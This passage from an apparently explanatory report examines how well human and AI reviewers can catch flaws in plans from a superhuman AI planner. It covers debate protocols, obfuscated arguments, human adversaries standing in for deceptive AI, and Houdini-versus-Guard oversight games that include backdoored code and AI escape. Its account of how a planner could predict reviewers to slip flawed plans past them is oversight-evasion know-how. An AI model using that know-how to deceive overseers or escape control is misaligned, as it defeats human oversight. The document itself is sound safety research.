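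The team recruited 43 researchers, let them choose topics they knew, and randomly assigned each researcher an idea within those topics. An idea's earlier score did not affect whether anyone carried it out, which avoids the selective labels problem. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on each project and wrote a short paper about the results. Another 58 experts then reviewed the papers and code without knowing whether a person or an AI had proposed the idea.

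| Average score out of 10 | 24 AI ideas, before and after | 19 human ideas, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.8, 4.7 | 4.9, 4.9 |
| Excitement | 5.7, 3.9 | 4.4, 4.5 |
| Effectiveness | 6.0, 4.1 | 4.8, 4.8 |
| Overall | 5.4, 3.4 | 4.6, 4.0 |

Experts considerably overestimated how well the AI's ideas would work, but were about right on average about the human ideas. The AI ideas' final scores were lower than the human ideas' on every measure, though with only 43 projects these differences could be due to chance. Scores dropped more for the AI ideas than for the human ideas, and that difference is statistically significant on all four measures. A panel that had learned from human proposals how far to trust its first impression might therefore trust an AI planner's proposals too much.

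The experts were right on average, but the study doesn't show that they could tell which ideas would work. The correlation between an idea's effectiveness score before execution and its score afterwards was 0.17 for AI ideas and 0.02 for human ones, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. For the overall score, the correlations were −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ones. These estimates are imprecise because, with 24 ideas, a measured correlation of 0.17 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.25 to 0.54. Disagreement among reviewers also pushes such correlations towards zero, so the experts may have had some foresight that the study didn't detect.

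The reviewers' comments suggest one reason. Before execution, they often assumed that a method would work and judged how interesting that would be. They paid little attention to experimental design. Once they had results, they noticed missing comparisons, heavy computing requirements and badly chosen measures. Some problems could be seen without results. One AI idea, for example, called for a dataset that did not exist. For six of the AI ideas, the people carrying them out also replaced a proposed human evaluation with a cheaper automatic one, but Si and colleagues found the same pattern when they left those six out.

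### Choosing the better of two ideas

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, asked experts the easier question of which of two research ideas had performed better on a set of standard tests. The correct answers came from published papers. Twenty-five researchers, five for each of five topics, judged 45 pairs of ideas and spent about nine minutes on each pair.

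The experts' majority vote was right 48.9% of the time, which is about chance. Using only the best performer on each topic, chosen with hindsight, raised accuracy to 60%. For a choice between two items, 60% corresponds to a d′ of about 0.36, compared with about 0.6 for the programmers who judged assertions.

Individual experts agreed with their group's majority 75.1% of the time, compared with the 69% expected if five people tossed coins. Most of the experts' predictions therefore look like separate guesses. But the experts shared at least one weakness, which was favouring mathematically complex ideas that turned out not to work.

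The result may understate experts' accuracy. With only 45 pairs, their true accuracy could plausibly be as high as 63%. The pairs also seem to have been unusually hard. Wen and colleagues built an AI system by training GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier comparisons and giving it a literature search tool. The system was right on 77% of 1,585 pairs but on only 64.4% of these 45.

The same system scored 63.6% on 33 unpublished comparisons, each between an existing method and a new idea that researchers had carried out. That score is hard to interpret without knowing how often the existing method won, because always betting against the new idea would score well if most new ideas fail. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) explores the same approach with much smaller models. Such forecasters might still help a panel, but they learn from thousands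 of past results, and a superhuman planner's most original plans might resemble none of them.

Both studies suggest that the detection rates from experiments with answer keys are rather optimistic. Experts judging ordinary ideas in their own field showed little ability to foresee results, even without a capability gap. However, AI research may be unusually hard to predict, because its theory is weak and trying an idea is often easier than reasoning about it. Pharmacologists, by contrast, have decades of trial records to draw on. Neither study asked anyone to look for a fatal flaw, which may be easier than ranking ideas that are all reasonable.

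### Plans with answers that someone already knows

When researchers cannot wait for a plan's results, the simplest substitute is to plant flaws in the plan and check whether reviewers find them. This works less well for a long plan than for a short function, because an experimenter can confirm that a ten-line function is correct before adding a flaw, but nobody can confirm that a 300-page drug programme is otherwise sound. If an experimenter changed a dose in the kidney programme and a reviewer correctly objected to the blood marker instead, the answer key would count that objection as a false alarm.

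Bowkis and colleagues propose a variant in which one team prompts an AI agent to hide errors in a set of research papers, and a second team tries to catch them with AI help. The exercise would show which types of error get past which kinds of review. It would still cover only errors the agent knew it was making.

They also suggest using completed research too recent to be in the model's training data. Researchers could give an agent the notes, code and intermediate documents from a finished project and ask it to continue the work, since they already know how the project turned out. For plan review, a panel could judge a model's proposal for a drug trial whose results came out last month.

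Finished projects show results only for the plans that people carried out. If the model proposes a different drug or a different measurement, the old trial doesn't show whether the model's plan would have worked. Finished projects are therefore better suited to questions with one answer, such as whether a marker predicted the course of a disease, than to whole plans. They are also a biased sample, because somebody approved and funded all of them.

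Reviewers may also already know a project's result. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tested AI debates with questions about ten scientific and technological discoveries, and had to control for people who already knew the answers and for AI judges whose training data included them. Each new model also leaves fewer suitable projects. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using weaker models with earlier training data, which makes more projects usable but narrows the capability gap.

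A simulated world avoids several of these problems. Researchers can run every plan in it, including rejected and dangerous ones, and can run each a thousand times to average out luck. But the simulation contains only what its builders know. If they believed that the blood marker tracked kidney disease, the flawed programme would succeed in their simulation. A superhuman planner's best plans might also fail there because they relied on facts the builders had left out. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, regard accurate simulators as infeasible in fields such as medicine. Games like chess are an exception, because a simulator needs only their rules.

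The results of real experiments can also be disputed. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) describes an automated laboratory called A-Lab that made dozens of inorganic compounds, but how it identified them was later questioned. The paper also reports that only 38% of 24 autonomous research systems came with the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run. A plan can therefore appear to have succeeded when nobody can check whether it did.

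### Scoring forecasts instead of verdicts

A panel that must approve or reject a plan has no way to express that it will probably work. Asking each member for the probability of failure preserves that information. The Brier score is a common way to grade such forecasts. For each plan, it is

(p − o)²,

where p is the stated probability of failure and o is 1 if the plan fails and 0 if it succeeds. A reviewer's score is the average over all plans, and lower is better. The table shows three reviewers who forecast the same ten plans, three of which failed.

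| Reviewer | Forecasts of failure | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 30% for every plan | 0.21 |
| Overconfident | 100% for three plans, two of which failed; 0% for the other seven, one of which failed | 0.20 |
| Calibrated | 67% for the same three plans, 14% for the same seven | 0.15 |

The overconfident reviewer was much better than the cautious one at picking out bad plans, but scored only slightly better because of claiming certainty. The calibrated reviewer sorted the plans the same way as the overconfident one, but expressed some doubt and so scored better.

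The rule also separates judgement from luck. If a plan's true chance of failure is q, a reviewer who states p can expect a score of

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term is the reviewer's error, which is zero for anyone who states the true chance. The second is luck, which is the same for everyone who forecasts a given plan. Comparing reviewers' scores is therefore fair when they reviewed the same plans, but not when one panel reviewed risky plans and another reviewed safe ones.

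Forecasts don't solve the problem of selective labels, since forecasts for rejected plans are never scored. Scoring them also requires many plans when failures are rare. If 2% of plans fail, it would take about 3,000 completed plans to distinguish a reviewer who always says 2% from one who always says 1%. The Brier score also penalizes a wrong forecast equally whether the failure is harmless or lethal.

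An organisation could get quicker feedback by asking reviewers to forecast early results, but this works only if those results are connected to the plan's real purpose. The kidney panel could correctly forecast that the drug would lower the blood marker, earn excellent scores, and still approve a useless drug.

### Checks that need no outcome

Reviewers can detect some mistakes without knowing the outcome, because two contradictory answers cannot both be right. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, looked for such contradictions in AI systems. A chess engine gave opposing evaluations of equivalent positions. GPT-4 forecast that a sports record would move back and forth over time, although a record can only improve. An AI judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a felony to the defendant's criminal record.

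The method still works when the system is far better than the people checking it, because they only need to know that the answers should agree. They could ask the planner for the kidney programme twice, changing only the compound's name, and see whether the dose changed.

Researchers can test reviewers by having two panels independently judge the same plans. If the panels disagree on 30% of the plans, one panel must be wrong each time, so their average error rate is at least 15%. It could be much higher, because both panels can make the same mistake.

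Goel and colleagues tried to grade research plans with rubrics, lists of features that a good plan should have. An AI model read a finished paper, identified the researchers' original goal, and wrote a rubric, which a second model cut to ten items. A grading model counted how many items a new plan satisfied without breaking any of seven general guidelines, such as giving specific details. The team then used these grades to train a model to write better plans.

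Over 225 hours, machine learning experts approved 84% of the rubric items and preferred the trained model's plans to the original model's for 70% of the goals. They also thought the trained model's plans were more likely to lead to better outcomes. But nobody carried out the plans, and advance judgements of this kind were nearly unrelated to results in the study by Si and colleagues.

A rubric mainly measures whether a plan covers what earlier researchers found necessary. A rubric based on a successful trial of another kidney drug might list the blood marker as a required measurement, in which case the flawed programme would earn a point for its central mistake. A superhuman planner that found a better way to reach the same goal could lose points for leaving out steps it no longer needed. Training for a high grade also made plans much longer in early experiments, because longer plans tend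 to satisfy more items, so Goel and colleagues had to impose a length limit.

### Designing oversight that tolerates some human errors

If nobody can measure exactly how often reviewers are wrong, an alternative is to design a procedure that gives the right answer despite some mistakes. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) proposes such a procedure for debate, a form of scalable oversight in which two AI systems argue about a claim and people judge the points it depends on.

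Irving, of the UK AI Security Institute, assumes that people answer at most a small fraction ε of questions wrongly, and that nobody knows which ones. One debater, Alice, argues that a claim is true, and the other, Bob, tries to refute it. Before they begin, Bob chooses a rule that marks at most a fraction ε of all questions as ones people get wrong. Whenever the debate depends on a marked question, Bob may replace the human answer with any other.

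When the debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can then win only if her argument would survive any set of human errors of that size. If the case for the kidney programme rested on a single human judgement that the marker tracks the disease, Bob could overturn it, so Alice would need independent support, such as measurements of kidney function.

The result depends on which questions count towards ε. Irving notes that skilled debaters may ask people very different questions from those they normally face. Suppose people get only 1 in 1,000 ordinary questions wrong. If debaters draw half of their questions from the ones people get wrong, people will be wrong about half the time.

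The researcher Wei Dai objected that nobody can check ε by experiment, because many of the questions that matter have no known answers against which to compare people's answers. Dai also doubted that many arguments would survive, because if Bob can choose what to mark after seeing the claim, he can mark every question relevant to it, and those may be a tiny fraction of all possible questions.

Irving offered two ways to set ε. If larger, more expert teams with more time give more accurate answers, researchers can compare those answers with ordinary ones to roughly estimate the error rate, provided they know which questions to sample. Otherwise, they can raise ε until the procedure stops making useful progress and then lower it a little, though Irving conceded that this option "isn't amazing".

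Dai's objection about measurement still largely holds after both replies. The first method compares ordinary answers with better-resourced ones, so it reveals only the mistakes that more resources correct. A larger team of physicists in 1880, for example, would probably still have believed in the aether. The second method finds how much error the procedure can tolerate, which may be less than people actually make. If so, the guarantee would fail without anyone noticing.

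Later theory still depends on human judgement. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents a simpler debate procedure with worst-case guarantees for a class of sufficiently stable problems. It proves that the procedure is optimal, in a technical sense, unless one assumes more about the structure of human judgements. Testing such an assumption on questions without known answers would run into the problem Dai raised.

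## Whether skilled human adversaries can stand in for a superhuman planner

Researchers can work around the lack of known answers by asking an expert who knows the right answer to argue for a wrong one. Reviewers then face an author who knows more than they do and is trying to mislead them, and the researchers can still score every verdict. In the kidney review, a pharmacologist who had seen unpublished results in which the blood marker failed could write the most convincing programme possible based on that marker, and the panel would judge it alongside honest programmes.

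Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, proposed experiments in which people play every part, including those of the AI systems. They proposed this because the AI systems of the time could handle only simple tasks, while the weaknesses of human judges might appear only in realistic arguments. Models can now argue well, but nobody has a superhuman planner to test, so a human expert with a hidden aim is still a candidate to stand in for one.

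### Summaries written to mislead

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) had annotators write two summaries of one aspect of a text, one honest and one with a deliberate flaw meant to be hard to detect. Other annotators then listed every fault they could find. They had no time limit and could consult the text, which was at most about 3,800 tokens long.

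Reviewers found the intended flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% of the time when they saw eight criticisms written by an AI model. Each figure has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so the improvement is probably real. The people who wrote the misleading summaries judged 73% of the unaided criticisms valid and 71% of the aided ones. But aided reviewers made more criticisms, so the number of invalid ones rose from roughly 0.2 to 0.4 per summary.

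The 27% is lower than the detection rates in the programming and question-answering experiments, but it measures only how often reviewers found the intended flaw. A reviewer who missed that flaw might still have sent the summary back because of another fault. Saunders and colleagues also had no set of equally serious accidental flaws for comparison, so their results don't show how much harder the intent to mislead made the task.

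The writers and reviewers came from the same pool of annotators. The writers knew what reviewers tend to look for, but they were no more capable than the reviewers. A better stand-in for a superhuman planner would need some advantage over the people checking its work.

### Advisers who have read the story

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) gave advisers an advantage over judges by hiding information from the judges. Judges had to choose between two answers to a question about a science fiction story, about 28,000 characters long, that only the advisers could read. In some sessions, a single adviser argued for an assigned answer, which had a 50% chance of being wrong. In others, two advisers debated, one for each answer. Advisers could show the judge short, verified quotations, and the judge could question the advisers and decide when to end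 the session. The 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, served as both advisers and judges.

Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 sessions with a single adviser. The difference is only just statistically significant (p = 0.04), and the single-adviser sessions began partway through the study, so the two sets of participants were not the same.

A deliberate liar is not necessarily harder to catch than a system that makes honest mistakes. Dishonest single advisers deceived the judge 40% of the time, so judges caught them 60% of the time. If half of the advisers were dishonest, an overall accuracy of 74% means that judges wrongly rejected about 12% of the honest ones. Together, these rates give a d′ of about 1.4. The programmers judging assertions and the people checking GPT-3.5's answers faced only honest mistakes, yet their d′ was only about 0.6.

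The judges had unusual advantages, though. They knew half the advisers were lying, and they could demand quotations they were able to understand. They also started with no opinion about the story, whereas the kidney panel would already trust the blood marker.

In 52% of the wrong verdicts with a single adviser, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest adviser. An opponent who has read the same story can supply that evidence, which is probably why debate helped. Of the debates that judges got wrong, 46% involved an honest debater who failed to make good use of the evidence. Judges had stopped a quarter of the debates they got wrong after one round, before either side could answer the other.

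Debate does not always help, even with similar material. Michael and colleagues describe earlier experiments by Parrish and colleagues in which debates with at most one rebuttal did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. Those judges had 90 seconds to skim the text, so they may have relied less on the debaters. They also couldn't ask questions. An organisation that used debates to review plans could therefore lose the benefit because of seemingly minor details.

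Judges also differed in skill, and the two best were right in all of their combined 36 debates. Irving and Askell had suggested that debate might help judges above a certain level of ability and amplify the mistakes of those below it. If they are right, the average result for student judges could overstate or understate how well a panel of specialists would judge.

### A weak chess player with three advisers

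In the experiments with stories, the judge could have erased the advisers' advantage by spending an hour reading. In chess, the advisers' advantage is skill, which a weaker player cannot match so easily. Users of the forum LessWrong tested this kind of advantage in 2023 in *Deception Chess*. A weak player faced a computer opponent with help from three stronger players, one honest and two trying to make the player lose. The player did not know which adviser was honest.

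In the first game, the weak player was rated roughly 800 to 900, the advisers about 1500 to 1600, and the computer an estimated 1200 to 1300. The weak player, rated about 400 points below the computer, should score about 9% against it on average, while an adviser, rated about 300 points above it, should score about 85%. Good advice could therefore make the weak player likely to win.

The weak player won after about two and a half hours of play and discussion, but thought one of the liars was 70% likely to be the honest adviser. The player had mostly judged each move on its merits and avoided anything that looked risky. This is encouraging for plan review because it suggests a reviewer can make good decisions without knowing whom to trust.

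One of the liars gave mostly good advice to build trust and planned to cause serious damage later, but the computer collapsed first. The same liar also invented a worry about losing the queen to steer the player away from what looked like the best move. The worry turned out to be correct, and the lie may have saved the game. The player also rejected a good suggestion from the honest adviser because it involved a suspicious-looking sacrifice. In plan review, that rejection would count as a false alarm.

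The organiser ran only one more game, which the player lost. This time the player was a beginner and the advisers were stronger than before. The wider gap in skill may have helped the lying advisers, but the player was also short of time and confused by chess notation. Two games under such different conditions can't establish a trend.

### When neither side can find the flaw

The hardest problem for this kind of review appeared in experiments with physics questions. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues used human experts as "stand-ins for highly capable ML systems". One of their questions was whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. Two people who understood the problem argued for different answers, and a judge who did not understand it had to choose between them.

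The researchers wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. Their early debates were unreliable even when intelligent, motivated judges spent about an hour on them, because dishonest debaters often avoided making precise claims. The researchers then made debaters split their arguments into specific claims and argue about one at a time. This solved several problems but exposed another, which Barnes and Christiano called the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update*. A dishonest debater can give a long argument that contains a fatal flaw neither side knows how to find.

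Suppose the question is whether a very large number is prime. The honest debater uses a standard test that proves it is not, but doesn't reveal its factors. The dishonest debater says that the number has no factors below a certain value and none above it, and is therefore prime. At least one of these claims must be false, but the honest debater cannot say which without knowing something about the factors, and no computer may be powerful enough to find them. Barnes and Christiano offer this only as an illustration. In this case the honest debater could probably explain to the judge why failing to find the mistake is such weak evidence that there isn't one.

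In a longer argument, the judge may have no clue where the error is. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, one of which is false. A judge who checks ten steps at random has a 1% chance of finding the false one, and would have to check 950 for a 95% chance. The honest debater can say only that there must be a mistake somewhere. But a dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument of the same length, and the judge could hardly tell the two cases apart.

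Human uncertainty makes long arguments even harder to judge. In the honest physics arguments that Barnes and Christiano published, the two sides' largest disagreement about any single claim was over whether it was certain or about 96% likely. If an argument needs 30 such claims to be true, and each independently has a 96% chance, all 30 are true only 29% of the time. A judge would have to distinguish 96% from near-certainty to know whether to accept the argument.

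Barnes and Christiano concluded that a dishonest debater could probably construct such an argument for every physics question they were studying. The problem also limits how much an AI critic can help a panel, since the critic may have no specific flaw to point to. A physician on the kidney panel might rightly distrust the blood marker after seeing similar markers fail, but be unable to identify a false step in the planner's 300 pages.

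Michael and colleagues did not find obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem in their debates. Their debaters could settle many disputes by quoting the story, which the physics debaters could not do. A drug programme falls between the two, since the panel can look up past trials but not how a new compound will behave over five years.

### Rules that reject fragile arguments

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) described the question of whether debate can avoid obfuscated arguments as an active area of research. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposed one answer. In its version of debate, one debater, Alice, breaks an argument into smaller claims, and the other, Bob, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice must then pick one of Bob's probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low.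 If neither can find a flaw in the other's work, Bob wins, so Alice gains nothing from a mistake that nobody can find.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice without much more computing power than she has. (An early version had an error in the main theorem, which three of the team later fixed.) But Bob can also defeat some correct arguments by giving slightly low probabilities to many of their claims. An honest Alice can be sure of winning only with an argument that still holds if those probabilities change slightly.

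The later procedure in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* illustrates this requirement. Suppose a claim counts as true if most of 99 published papers support it. If Alice says that 66 papers do but the claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 do not support it. If Bob checks ten of the 66 at random, he has about a 96% chance of finding at least one of the 17. If Alice says that only 50 papers support the claim, one bad paper is enough to overturn it, and ten checks would find that paper only 20% of the time. Bob may therefore object that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, and Alice loses.

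Even robust arguments can require a lot of checking if each paper has to be broken down further. With a one-in-four chance of choosing correctly at each of five levels, Bob would reach a flaw about once in 1,000 attempts. Bob would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of finding one, and each attempt ends with a question for a human judge. Those 3,000 questions are far fewer than the billions at the bottom of the whole argument, but too many for the kidney panel unless it trained a model to imitate its judgements.

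These rules would reduce the miss rate but cause more false alarms. Many good plans depend on a single fact, such as that a particular molecule blocks a particular receptor. A superhuman planner might be right about that fact but have no second line of evidence for it.

### What people can and cannot supply

Human adversaries plant flaws deliberately, and they often know what reviewers tend to overlook. But they can't use concepts that no human has, so a person could at least understand any flaw they plant.

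Human adversaries also make few attempts. Suppose 1 in 100 possible misleading programmes would get past the panel. A pharmacologist who writes one has a 1% chance of success. A system that drafts 1,000 will almost certainly produce some that would pass, but it benefits only if it can tell which ones they are. If it can predict the panel's verdicts perfectly, the panel will approve nearly every flawed programme it submits. If it has to choose at random, its chance is still 1%. The better a planner can predict its reviewers, the more a test with human adversaries understates the danger. Training the planner on reviewers' approval could teach it to predict them.

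Flaws that people plant can also be harder to catch than a system's own, as with the bugs that contractors inserted to test CriticGPT. An adversary told to include a flaw may choose something that a planner would never do, such as misreporting a minor detail in a summary. Reviewers might miss it because it is unusual or unimportant.

Researchers can give the adversary a larger advantage over reviewers in several ways, but each provides only part of what a superhuman planner would have. They can hide information from the reviewers, but reviewers would usually understand that information at once if they saw it. Giving the adversary weeks and the reviewers hours lets the adversary prepare better and write more drafts, but the adversary still thinks as a person does.

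Giving human advisers a chess engine would bring them closer to superhuman planning. They would know which moves lose many turns later, and researchers could use an engine to score the player's choices. But an engine gives moves and evaluations without explaining them in words, so an honest adviser might know that a move was best and be unable to say why, while a dishonest one could invent a reason. This would realistically test how people follow advice that nobody can explain. It would be less useful for predicting how they handle missing facts, because a chess player knows all the rules and can see the whole board.

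### Whether failure against people sets a lower bound

If people cannot catch the flaws in a human expert's work, they would presumably do no better with a superhuman planner's. Barnes and colleagues argue similarly that if non-experts cannot get experts to give helpful answers, it will probably also be difficult to train AI systems with superhuman expertise to do so.

The argument is sound for the worst case. Let m(s) be the miss rate when an adversary uses strategy s. If the planner can use every strategy that people can, and the reviewers, their tools and their false alarm rate stay the same, then

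highest m(s) available to the planner ≥ highest m(s) available to people,

because adding options cannot lower the maximum. If pharmacologists got misleading programmes past the kidney panel 40% of the time, a planner with the same aim and all of their abilities could do at least as well.

Greater knowledge does not guarantee that a planner is better at deception. In the experiments by Michael and colleagues, judges caught GPT-4 in 87% of the cases where it argued for the wrong answer, compared with 60% for human advisers. GPT-4 had more knowledge than any of the student advisers in most subjects, but it was worse at deceiving judges, possibly because it was trained to be honest. Later models are much more capable and may not have this weakness.

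The annotators studied by Saunders and colleagues could choose any flaw they liked, whereas a planner trying to cause a specific harm must get a plan that causes that harm past reviewers. The study's 73% miss rate therefore does not show that reviewers would miss at least 73% of dangerous plans. It also isn't a lower bound for a planner that is honestly mistaken, because that planner would not be choosing its errors to escape notice.

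The argument also fails when an AI critic is added, because the critic may improve along with the planner. In almost half of the debates that judges got wrong in the experiments by Michael and colleagues, the honest debater had missed useful evidence that a better debater might have found. People could therefore fail when the critic and adversary are both human but succeed when both are superhuman. The obfuscated arguments problem is one reason to doubt that this would always happen, since even a stronger critic may be unable to find the flaw in an argument.

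Success against human adversaries is much less informative than failure. If the kidney panel caught every misleading programme that pharmacologists wrote, that would show it could resist the strategies people can devise in a few weeks. A superhuman planner could still use strategies that the pharmacologists hadn't found.

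## Whether detection rates can be extrapolated across model generations

Tests with human adversaries cannot include strategies that no person would think of. Researchers could try to get past this limit by measuring how often reviewers catch flaws in plans from successively more capable AI systems, then extending the trend to a superhuman planner. If the kidney panel caught 70% of the flaws in one model's plans, 60% in its successor's and 50% in the next one's, the panel might expect to catch 40% in the one after that.

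### Rating overseers and the systems they oversee

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) developed a method for this kind of extrapolation. They treat oversight as a game in which a "Houdini" tries to get past oversight and a "Guard" tries to stop it. They had AI models of varying ability play both roles, recorded how often each Guard beat each Houdini, and used the results to give every model a separate rating for each role.

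The ratings work like Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often each will win. If the Guard's rating is G and the Houdini's is H, then

Guard's chance of winning = 1 / [1 + 10^((H − G)/400)].

If the Guard and the Houdini have equal ratings, the Guard has a 50% chance of winning. If the Houdini is rated 400 points higher, the exponent is 1 and the Guard's chance is 1/(1 + 10), or about 9%.

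That 9% follows only from a gap between oversight ratings. Predicting oversight of future models also requires knowing how these ratings change as models' general capability increases. Engels and colleagues measured general capability with scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers, but they acknowledge that these scores may partly reflect how likeable the answers are.

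Researchers expected a model's oversight rating to stay flat until the model was capable enough to play the game, then rise in a straight line until extra ability no longer helped. At the low end, for example, a toddler loses every game of chess, and at the high end, two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw. The models roughly followed this pattern in a simple counting game, where their ratings levelled off once they had found the winning strategy.

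A 400-point gap in general capability can therefore have very different effects in different games. Suppose a Guard and a Houdini are evenly matched, and the Houdini then gains 400 points of general capability. If the Houdini's oversight rating rises by half a point for each general point, the Guard's chance of winning falls from 50% to 24%. If the extra capability doesn't help in that game, the chance stays at 50%.

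### Four games between AI models

Engels and colleagues fitted these lines for four games and estimated how often oversight would succeed if the overseen system scored 400 points higher than the first Guard in general capability.

| Game | Guard's task | What greater general capability does | Estimated success at a 400-point general gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Villagers must work out which player is secretly killing them | Helps both roles, Guards more | 13.5% |
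| Debate | A judge must decide which of two debaters is right | Helps judges but not debaters | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot hidden malicious behaviour in a program | Helps Houdinis much more than Guards | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping a fictional company | Helps Guards, with little effect on Houdinis | 9.4% |

The 9.4% for Wargames is close to the 9% calculated above only by coincidence, because the table's gap is in general capability.

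The estimates also allow for oversight in several steps, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still, and so on up to the target. Shorter steps are easier, but every step has to succeed. Suppose Guards have a 400-point advantage over equally capable Houdinis, and both ratings rise by one point per general point. Overseeing a system 400 points more capable in a single step then succeeds 50% of the time. With two steps of 200 points, each succeeds 76% of the time and both succeed 58% of the time. With three steps, all succeed 56% of the time. Engels and colleagues used the best number of steps for each game, so the percentages in the table are the highest their fitted lines give.

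Debate has by far the highest estimate, but a judge who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time. In the other three games, a player acting at random would almost never win.

All the players were AI models, with general ratings from 1103 to 1377. The largest gap between any two was 274 points, so the estimates for a 400-point gap extend the lines beyond the data. In Backdoor Code, even the strongest Houdinis won at most about half their games against the weakest Guards. The 10.0% estimate assumes that the lines stay straight outside the tested range and that neither rating levels off.

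The results are even harder to apply to a human panel. People do not become more capable each time a developer releases a model, so the improvement in Guards is relevant only to the panel's AI tools. The Houdinis' improvement matters for the people themselves, and it occurred in Mafia and Backdoor Code but hardly at all in Debate and Wargames. Someone who had studied only one of these games could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about another, and none closely resembles reviewing a drug programme.

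### More persuasive advisers

In earlier experiments, too, the effect of a more capable system depended on how reviewers used it. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used language models as advisers on questions about science fiction stories that only the advisers could read. Michael and colleagues had used a similar setup with human advisers. To make the advisers more persuasive, the researchers had a model write up to 32 versions of an argument and another model pick the most convincing.

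When a single adviser argued for an answer that had a 50% chance of being wrong, judges became less accurate as the adviser became more persuasive. In debates, where two advisers argued for opposite answers, judges became more accurate as both became more persuasive. Selecting for persuasiveness helped single advisers more when they were wrong, perhaps because ordinary training had already made the models good at defending correct answers. In debates, this selection helped the side with the correct answer more.

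These trends come from AI judges. Khan and colleagues also tested human judges, but only with the most persuasive advisers. The human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with a single adviser and 60% without help. Debate helped people, but the study doesn't show whether they would follow the same trends as the AI judges.

The debates also relied on a tool that verified quotations from the story. AI judges became less accurate when advisers could not quote the story, because those defending wrong answers could lie more easily. A drug programme would allow only some of this checking.

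*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended this work to nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and science questions, again using AI models in place of human judges. Stronger debaters still made judges more accurate, but by less than in previous studies. On tasks where the judge lacked skill rather than information, debate had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone. This is discouraging for plan review because a superhuman planner's advantage would lie largely in skill.

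Kenton and colleagues also let a single adviser choose which answer to defend. It convinced judges as easily when it chose the wrong answer as when it chose the right one. Such a judge adds nothing, but can appear to improve with each new model. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of the adviser's answers, right or wrong, and there are two possible answers. If the adviser is right 70% of the time, the judge is right 66% of the time. If a newer adviser is right 95% of the time, the judge's accuracy rises to 86%, although d′ is zero in both cases.

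Both sets of experiments used models that developers have long since surpassed, so the results are better evidence of which factors affect error detection than of current detection rates.

A more direct test would give similar people the same task with several generations of model. Few of the human experiments described so far resemble this, and the two by Recchia and colleagues differed in much more than the model. Michael and colleagues found that debates between copies of GPT-4 did not help human judges, while Khan and colleagues found that debates between copies of the later GPT-4-Turbo did. The newer model may not explain the difference, because Khan and colleagues also selected each argument from 16 candidates and used different judges and rules.

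### When a lower detection rate means fewer missed flaws

Even a reliable forecast of the detection rate would not show whether the danger was rising. A better planner makes fewer mistakes, and the ones that disappear first may be the ones reviewers would have caught. If reviewers catch 90% of obvious flaws and 20% of subtle ones, whichever model wrote the plan, then removing only obvious flaws lowers the overall detection rate while also reducing the number of flaws missed.

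| Per 100 plans | First model | Its successor |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious flaws | 15 | 2 |
| Subtle flaws | 5 | 4 |
| Obvious flaws caught | 13.5 | 1.8 |
| Subtle flaws caught | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Detection rate | 73% | 43% |
| Flaws missed | 5.5 | 3.4 |

The detection rate falls by 29 percentage points, yet fewer flaws get through. Reviewers catch each type of flaw as often as before, so the drop comes entirely from the change in the mix of flaws.

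Extending this trend in a straight line would give a detection rate of about 14% for the next model. That is impossible if that model makes only these two types of flaw, because reviewers catch at least 20% of each. A forecaster would do better to predict how many flaws of each type the model will make and what share of each type reviewers will catch. This requires a definition of "subtle" that does not depend on whether reviewers missed the flaw, such as one based on how long an expert needs to confirm the flaw once someone has pointed it out.

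The number of missed backdoors can rise even if the detection rate stays the same. In Backdoor Code, more capable Houdinis, the models that write the backdoors, won more often because they produced more backdoors that worked. Their working backdoors were no more likely to escape detection than those of less capable models. If Guards catch 60% of working backdoors and the number of working backdoors rises from 20 to 60, the number missed rises from 8 to 24.

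Chan and colleagues write that, in automated AI research, more capable systems might make fewer errors, which would reduce the need for oversight, but people might find the remaining errors harder to notice.

Despite the improvement in the table, total harm would rise if the organisation carried out more than about 1.6 times as many of the successor's plans, or if each missed flaw did more than about 1.6 times as much damage on average.

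### Why a past trend might not continue

Detection may fall slowly for several generations and then fall sharply. Suppose reviewers can recognise a flaw only if they follow all ten steps of the argument that leads to it. If they have an independent 99% chance of following each step, they can recognise the flaw 90% of the time. At 95% per step this falls to 60%, at 90% to 35%, and at 80% to 11%. So reviewers who still understood most of each plan could miss most of its flaws.

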